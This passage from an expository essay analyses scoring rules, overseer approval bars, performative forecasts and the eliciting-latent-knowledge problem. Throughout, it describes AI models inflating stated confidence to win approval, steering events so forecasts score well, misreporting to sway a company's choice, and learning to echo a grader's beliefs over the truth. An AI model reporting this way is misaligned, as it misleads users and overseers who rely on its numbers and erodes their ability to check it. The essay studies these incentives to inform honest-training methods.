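| 0.65 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.65 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |

For the Brier score, the right bar is the cutoff plus √*v*. The bar is different for other strictly proper rules because they penalize the same exaggeration by different amounts. With the log score and an approval worth 0.04 on that scale, it would be about 0.82. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, as long as approval isn't worth too much, a bar chosen this way sorts agents as well as if the overseer could see their credences. This holds for every strictly proper score and any mix of credences among the agents, so the overseer doesn't need to know how many are overclaiming.

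The approvals are correct, but the reported credences are not, because every agent with a credence between 0.7 and 0.9 reports 0.9. If those credences are well calibrated and evenly spread, updates that the agents rate at 90% will succeed only 80% of the time. A reader can't correct for this, because a report of 0.9 could come from any credence in that range.

An overseer who uses the report only to approve or decline loses nothing from the inflation, but it matters when someone else relies on the number. Lovén and Tarkoma's examples include a clinician who reads a triage score, a group that averages several forecasts, and a company that uses the report to set a premium.

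### Why the best approval rule distorts reports

A gentler approval rule can keep reports nearly honest but sort badly. Suppose the probability of approval equals the report. With *v* = 0.04, the agent's best report is *p* + 0.02 at almost every credence, so the overseer can subtract 0.02 to recover *p*. (A rater's small bonus for sounding sure can have the same effect.) But an agent with a credence of 0.3 would get approval 32% of the time, even though the overseer never wants to approve at that credence.

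Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule of this kind is optimal. The overseer wants approval to be certain above a credence of 0.7 and impossible below it, and any rule that achieves this makes all the agents between the cutoff and the bar give the same report. Honesty is optimal for every agent only under rules that ignore the report, and those rules can't sort agents. The distortion therefore comes from the overseer's best choice of rule, and an agent that cares only about its total reward would inflate its report even with no interest in deceiving anyone.

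The sharp bar isn't essential to this result. The overseer could instead approve reports between 0.7 and 0.9 with probability (*r* − 0.7)²/0.04, approve everything higher and decline everything lower. Between 0.7 and 0.9, the agent's payoff is then

(*r* − 0.7)² − (*r* − *p*)² = (*p* − 0.7)(2*r* − 0.7 − *p*),

which rises with *r* if *p* is above 0.7 and falls if *p* is below. Agents above the cutoff climb all the way to 0.9, and those below it stay honest. What the overseer does need is steepness. In this example, a straight ramp has to go from no approval to certain approval over a range no wider than 0.1, such as from 0.8 to 0.9. If an organization insists on a slightly more gradual rule, the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in slope, so a small shortfall does little harm.

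Requiring a higher report also stops working if approval is worth too much. An agent with a credence of 0.7 loses at most 0.3² = 0.09 in expected score by overstating it, since it can't report more than 1. If approval is worth 0.16, even a required report of 1 admits every agent with a credence above 0.6. The overseer can restore the correct cutoff of 0.7 by approving reports of 1 only 56% of the time, which lowers the expected value of making one to 0.09. But this rejects almost half of the good requests. The log score avoids the problem because a false claim of certainty has an infinite expected penalty.

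### Restoring honest numbers

Boutilier's extra payment would solve the problem here. If the developer subtracts 0.04 from the reward whenever the overseer approves, the agent no longer gains from approval, so its best report is its credence, and the overseer can move the bar back to 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma show that any scheme that makes honesty optimal must include a deduction equal to the value of approval. When a suitable bar exists, the deduction makes the reported numbers honest but doesn't improve the approvals. It also requires control of the agent's reward, which an overseer who receives a finished model doesn't have.

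Developers can also reduce the inflation by giving accuracy more weight. Multiplying the Brier penalty by four makes approval worth 0.01 in units of the new penalty, which lowers the bar to 0.8 and limits misreporting to credences between 0.7 and 0.8. Monitoring helps less, because a large sample of reports would show a suspicious cluster at exactly 0.9 but wouldn't change what each agent gains by reporting 0.9. Checking the claims against outcomes is also slow, since it takes about four times as many outcomes to detect an inflation half as large.

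These results are theorems about an ideal reward-maximizer, and Lovén and Tarkoma don't test them on trained models. Their overseer must also know how much approval is worth to the agent. If the overseer sets the bar at 0.9 but approval is actually worth 0.09, agents with credences as low as 0.6 will overstate their confidence to clear it. That worth depends on how the developer trained the agent, and a model that often fails to act on its stated confidence may not weigh accuracy against approval consistently.

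### Beliefs that change the facts

Accuracy-first philosophers face a related problem even when nobody makes a report, because a belief can affect events directly. In one of several such cases that Hilary Greaves published in 2013, Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that the first child is there is *x*, each of the ten has a 1 − *x*/2 chance of coming out to play.

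Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, work through the case with the Brier score. If Emily believes her eyes, *x* is 1 and each of the ten children has an even chance of coming out. The best she can do is to have a credence of 0.5 about each of them, for a total expected penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can instead make herself certain that there is no child on the grass, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that as well. Her only mistake is about the child in front of her, and her total penalty is 1. In general, the expected penalty is

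(1 − *x*)² + 10(*x*/2)(1 − *x*/2) = 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*²,

which is lowest at *x* = 0.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the incentive. The log score rules out complete certainty that the child isn't there, but a credence of 0.1 in the visible child would still lower Emily's expected penalty from about 6.9 to about 4.3. Strict properness compares credences with the probabilities of the events held fixed, but here those probabilities change with her credence. Greaves argued that any view that bases rational belief on accuracy alone implies that Emily should take this "epistemic bribe", even though it seems plainly irrational to deny what she can see.

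Konek and Levinstein reply that we can evaluate either the state of having certain credences or the act of adopting them. They use Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes. Actions are good if they make the world fit our desires, while beliefs are good if they fit the world, whatever they cause.

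Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She knows that all ten children will come out, and she also has conclusive evidence that the first child is on the grass. Given that evidence, being certain of all eleven children would be more accurate than her present state. She can't reach that more accurate state, because changing her mind about the first child would make the others less likely to come out, but she can still see that her present state is wrong. Only a person with a credence of 1 in the visible child and 0.5 in each of the others would see no better state. So a defender of the accuracy-first view can say that taking the bribe is a good act for someone who wants accuracy and that the resulting belief is still irrational.

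Two of Greaves's other cases separate the evaluations in different ways. In one, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. In the other, an insecure boss prefers employees who lack confidence, so an employee's chance of promotion is 1 minus their credence that they will be promoted.

| Case | Credence that it is best to adopt | Credence that approves of itself |
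|---|---|---|
| Emily and the child on the grass | 0 | 1 |
| Bob's jump | 0 or 1 | Any |
| The insecure boss | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Bob's expected Brier penalty at a credence of *x* is *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero at both extremes. If we judge his credence as an act, certainty of success is therefore as good as certainty of failure, and both are better than a credence of 0.5. Every credence is fine if we judge it as a state, since each one matches the chance it produces. Neither evaluation gives Bob a reason to prefer landing safely; that reason comes from his practical interests.

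Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, doubts that the accuracy-first view can be separated from consequences so easily. Carr's main example resembles Bob's. You are about to try a handstand, and your chance of succeeding will equal your credence that you will succeed. Before you learned this, your credence in success conditional on it was 0.5. If you conditionalize, you should adopt 0.5. But if you calculate expected accuracy the way decision theorists normally calculate expected utility, by considering what would happen if you adopted each credence, you should adopt 0 or 1.

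The usual accuracy arguments for conditionalization avoid this conflict by ignoring the effects of actually having a given set of credences. They score each possible set using the person's current credences about the world. Carr thinks this leaves the accuracy-first view with two options. If it counts those effects, as the ordinary calculation does, it can still explain rational belief as the pursuit of truth, but it has to give up conditionalization in cases like the handstand. (Michael Caie argues on similar grounds that it can be rational to violate the probability axioms.) If it ignores the effects, it keeps the familiar rules but loses the simple explanation that following them brings a person closer to the truth.

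Carr prefers the second option but says its supporters have to justify the special calculation. One possible justification is the contrast between beliefs and actions. It explains well why Emily's belief is bad, but it treats accuracy as a standard for beliefs and not a goal for believers to bring about. That weakens the first step of Joyce's original argument, that a rational person aims at accurate credences. When beliefs don't affect events, the two readings agree, so the dominance argument isn't affected in ordinary cases.

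### Forecasts that bring about their own accuracy

Separating states from acts doesn't protect a model in training, because the reward comes after a forecast has had its effects. Training strengthens whatever reports scored well, including those that scored well by changing the outcome. A model scored on eleven published forecasts would face a version of Emily's bribe if a false forecast about one event made the other ten easier to predict. Confidence reward hacking also relies on influencing the event being forecast, because the model gives a wrong answer so that its low stated confidence will be accurate.

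Suppose a model publishes a probability *r* that a bank will fail, and worried customers respond by withdrawing their money, which makes the chance of failure 0.3 + 0.6*r*. A forecast of 0.75 is honest in the sense that it remains true after publication, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, who studied such incentives in 2023, call such a forecast a fixed point. But the expected Brier penalty for publishing *r* is 0.3 − 0.2*r*², so the model scores best by announcing that failure is certain.

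| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Let *f* be the chance of failure after publication. The expected penalty is *f*(1 − *f*) + (*r* − *f*)². Normally a forecaster can reduce only the second term, which measures the error in the report. Here the model can also reduce the first term by making the event more predictable. Announcing certainty creates an error of 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the penalty, but it lowers the first term from 0.1875 to 0.09. The total penalty therefore falls, even though the customers get a false forecast and a bank that is more likely to fail.

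Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best-scoring forecasts are generally not fixed points. In their simulations, the errors were often larger than 5 to 10 percentage points. They found that for events with two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point if the forecast's influence is limited. No scoring rule can do this in general for events with three or more outcomes.

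A rule that works for the bank gives a score of *e*^(20*r*)(21 − 20*r*) if the bank fails and *e*^(20*r*)(1 − 20*r*) if it survives. For an event that the forecast can't affect, the expected score at a credence of *p* is *e*^(20*r*)(1 + 20(*p* − *r*)), which is highest at *r* = *p*, so the rule is strictly proper. For the bank, the highest-scoring forecast is 0.825 and the resulting chance of failure is 0.795, so the error shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. But in Schervish's terms, where a scoring rule is a mixture of decisions, this rule puts about nine million times as much weight on a cutoff of 0.9 as on one of 0.1. It would give a model almost no reason to distinguish small probabilities, and training on such uneven rewards would probably be unstable.

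Another approach is to seal some forecasts until the outcome is known and reward the model only for those. The model then can't gain by influencing the event, but it learns to forecast what will happen if nobody sees the forecast. If the bank has a 40% chance of failing when no forecast appears, the model will forecast 40%, and publishing that number will raise the chance to 54%.

The developer could instead retrain the model repeatedly, each time on outcomes that followed the previous model's forecasts, and treat those outcomes as given. If the first forecast is 0.5, the chance of failure is 0.6, so the next model forecasts 0.6. That raises the chance to 0.66, and the forecasts keep rising towards 0.75. This procedure ends at a fixed point because it never rewards a forecast for its own influence. Oesterheld and colleagues found that some alternative criteria, which judge a forecast against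 the outcomes it has already produced, also favor fixed points. In Konek and Levinstein's evaluation of states, a credence that is optimal when evaluated using that same credence is likewise a fixed point.

A fixed point can still be a bad result. For Bob, every credence is a fixed point, including a correct prediction that he will fall. If a public forecast has several fixed points, honest reporting doesn't determine which one a model settles on, and that choice could matter more to the public than the forecast's accuracy.

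A forecast can influence events when someone uses it to choose an action. Suppose a company asks a model for the chance that each of two plans will succeed, adopts the plan with the higher forecast, and scores only the forecast for that plan. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 5%. If the model is honest about both, the company chooses A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the model reports 0 for A and an honest 0.05 for B, the company chooses B and the expected penalty is 0.0475. The model therefore gets a better expected score by misreporting A's chances, which leads the company to adopt a plan with a 95% chance of failure.

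Lovén and Tarkoma credit Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with showing that such decision rules undermine proper scoring, and Yiling Chen and colleagues with finding the rules that preserve it. The company has to give every plan some chance of being chosen. If it also divides the score by the probability of choosing that plan, the two probabilities cancel on average, so the model expects the same total score as if the company had tried both plans, and honest forecasts are optimal. But the company must sometimes carry out the plan it expects to fail. If it does so 1% of the time, it has to multiply those scores by 100, which makes the reward very noisy.

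### When the grader doesn't know the truth

The examples so far assume that somebody eventually learns whether the update worked or the bank failed. For many questions, the developer can only ask a person or another model to judge the answer. A strictly proper scoring rule applied to that judgment rewards the model for reporting its credence that the grader will accept the claim.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a program contains a subtle fault. It is also 80% sure that the engineer who grades its answer will miss the fault and mark the program as correct. If the reward is 1 for agreeing with the engineer, answering "correct" has an expected reward of 0.8 and answering "faulty" has 0.2. If the model must instead state a probability that the program is correct, and the reward is a Brier score based on the engineer's verdict, it gets the best expected score by reporting 0.8, although its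 credence is 0.1.

Random mistakes by the grader do less damage than mistakes the model can predict. Suppose the engineer knows the truth but records the wrong verdict 10% of the time, regardless of the program. If a program has a 0.9 chance of being faulty, the chance of a "faulty" verdict is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so "faulty" is still the best answer. A model asked for the probability of a fault scores best by stating 0.82 instead of 0.9, but a developer who knows the error rate can convert the 0.82 back to 0.9.

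Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general difficulty in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The aim is to train a capable model to report what it believes, even about facts that its developers can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They represent the world as a network of variables that cause one another, and call a variable latent if the people asking about it can't observe it. In one example, a drone's operator sees the same laser sensor data as the drone's AI system but can't interpret it, so the sizes and shapes of nearby objects are latent for the operator.

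In their setup, the model answers with a single value, such as "the sun is shining", rather than a probability, and the answer counts as honest if it is the value the model considers most likely. The setup also differs from that of scoring rules because a scoring rule can reward a forecaster for each forecast, while a trained model has to remain honest with users who give it no reward. The developer therefore has to shape what the model is trying to do, as well as reward honesty during training.

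### When truthfulness and honesty coincide

Friedl and colleagues use football referees to show two ways in which an honest answer can be untruthful. One referee relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time. When they mistakenly report that a player is offside, the referee honestly repeats the mistake because the available information was misleading. A second referee has assistants who are always right, but believes that someone has bribed the assistants, and honestly makes a wrong call because the referee is mistaken about how they behave.

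If neither problem is present, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove that when a model's observations are enough to determine the answer, and the model is capable enough, its best guess is always correct. The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that performs nearly optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a nearly accurate model of how that environment works. In the true model, the right answer has a probability of 1 given the observations. Once the agent's probabilities are close enough to the true ones, it assigns the right answer a probability above 50%, so that answer is its best guess.

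Even a less capable model has a reason to be honest if the grader is always right, because a reward for correctness alone favors its best guess. Under that reward, the first referee would do best by honestly following the assistants, including when they were wrong.

### The impossibility theorem

If the grader makes predictable mistakes during training, a model that maximizes its reward will reproduce them, as in the example of the faulty program. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an "evaluation simulator", because it gives the answer the grader would believe. Their main theorem covers the more favorable case in which the grader makes no mistakes during training.

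Suppose an engineer labels thousands of programs, all simple enough to check, and every label is correct. A model could learn either of two policies:

- Answer "correct" if the program has no fault.
- Answer "correct" if the engineer would find no fault.

Both policies give the same answers to every training question, so they earn the same reward. They differ only when a user later submits a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest model calls that program faulty, while the evaluation simulator calls it correct.

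The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose the grader is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, and the training method doesn't favor one reward-maximizing model over another. Then training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. No feedback that depends only on the model's behavior can rule this out with certainty, because the two models behave identically wherever the developer gives feedback. Adding more programs of the same kind wouldn't help. Better tools for the engineer would make more faults visible and so reduce the number of cases where the policies differ, but probably not to zero.

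The theorem covers answers with a single value, but the argument extends to stated probabilities. If the grader's verdict always matches the truth during training, a model that forecasts the verdict and a model that forecasts the truth get the same Brier score. Rewarding confessions has the same limitation, since the judge can't verify all of them.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. Friedl and colleagues define an indifferent training method as one that, for all its developers know, could produce either kind of model. Real training methods are biased towards some solutions, and one of these biases might favor honesty. If a model already represents whether a program is faulty, reporting that fact might be easier than predicting what an engineer will notice. But if the model has been trained on a lot of human writing, predicting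 human judgments might be easier. There is evidence that some trained models follow their graders' preferences, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss, but which tendency is stronger is an empirical question.

The result also matters less where the truth becomes known. A developer who trains a model to forecast elections can usually score it on the actual results. If users then ask about similar elections, forecasting the truth and forecasting the grader's verdict may never lead to different answers. The danger is greatest when developers train a model on questions they can check and then rely on it for questions they cannot check.

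Methods that look inside the model might also avoid this problem, because the theorem covers only feedback based on behavior. If developers could read the model's belief that a program is faulty, they could tell the two policies apart on the unchecked cases. Friedl and colleagues leave such methods to future work. They also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear counterpart in the model's picture of the world. If the model uses very different concepts, it may be unclear which internal state a developer should read, or even what an honest answer would be.

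Reading the state is also difficult in practice. For example, the classifier that Herrmann and Levinstein tested on negated sentences wasn't simply tracking what the model took to be true. A developer could use an imperfect classifier to test a finished model and compare the classifier's output with other evidence. Rewarding the model according to the classifier is riskier, because the classifier then becomes another grader. The model could learn to produce internal activity that scores well, and the developer would again have to know whether the classifier was right in cases that nobody had checked.
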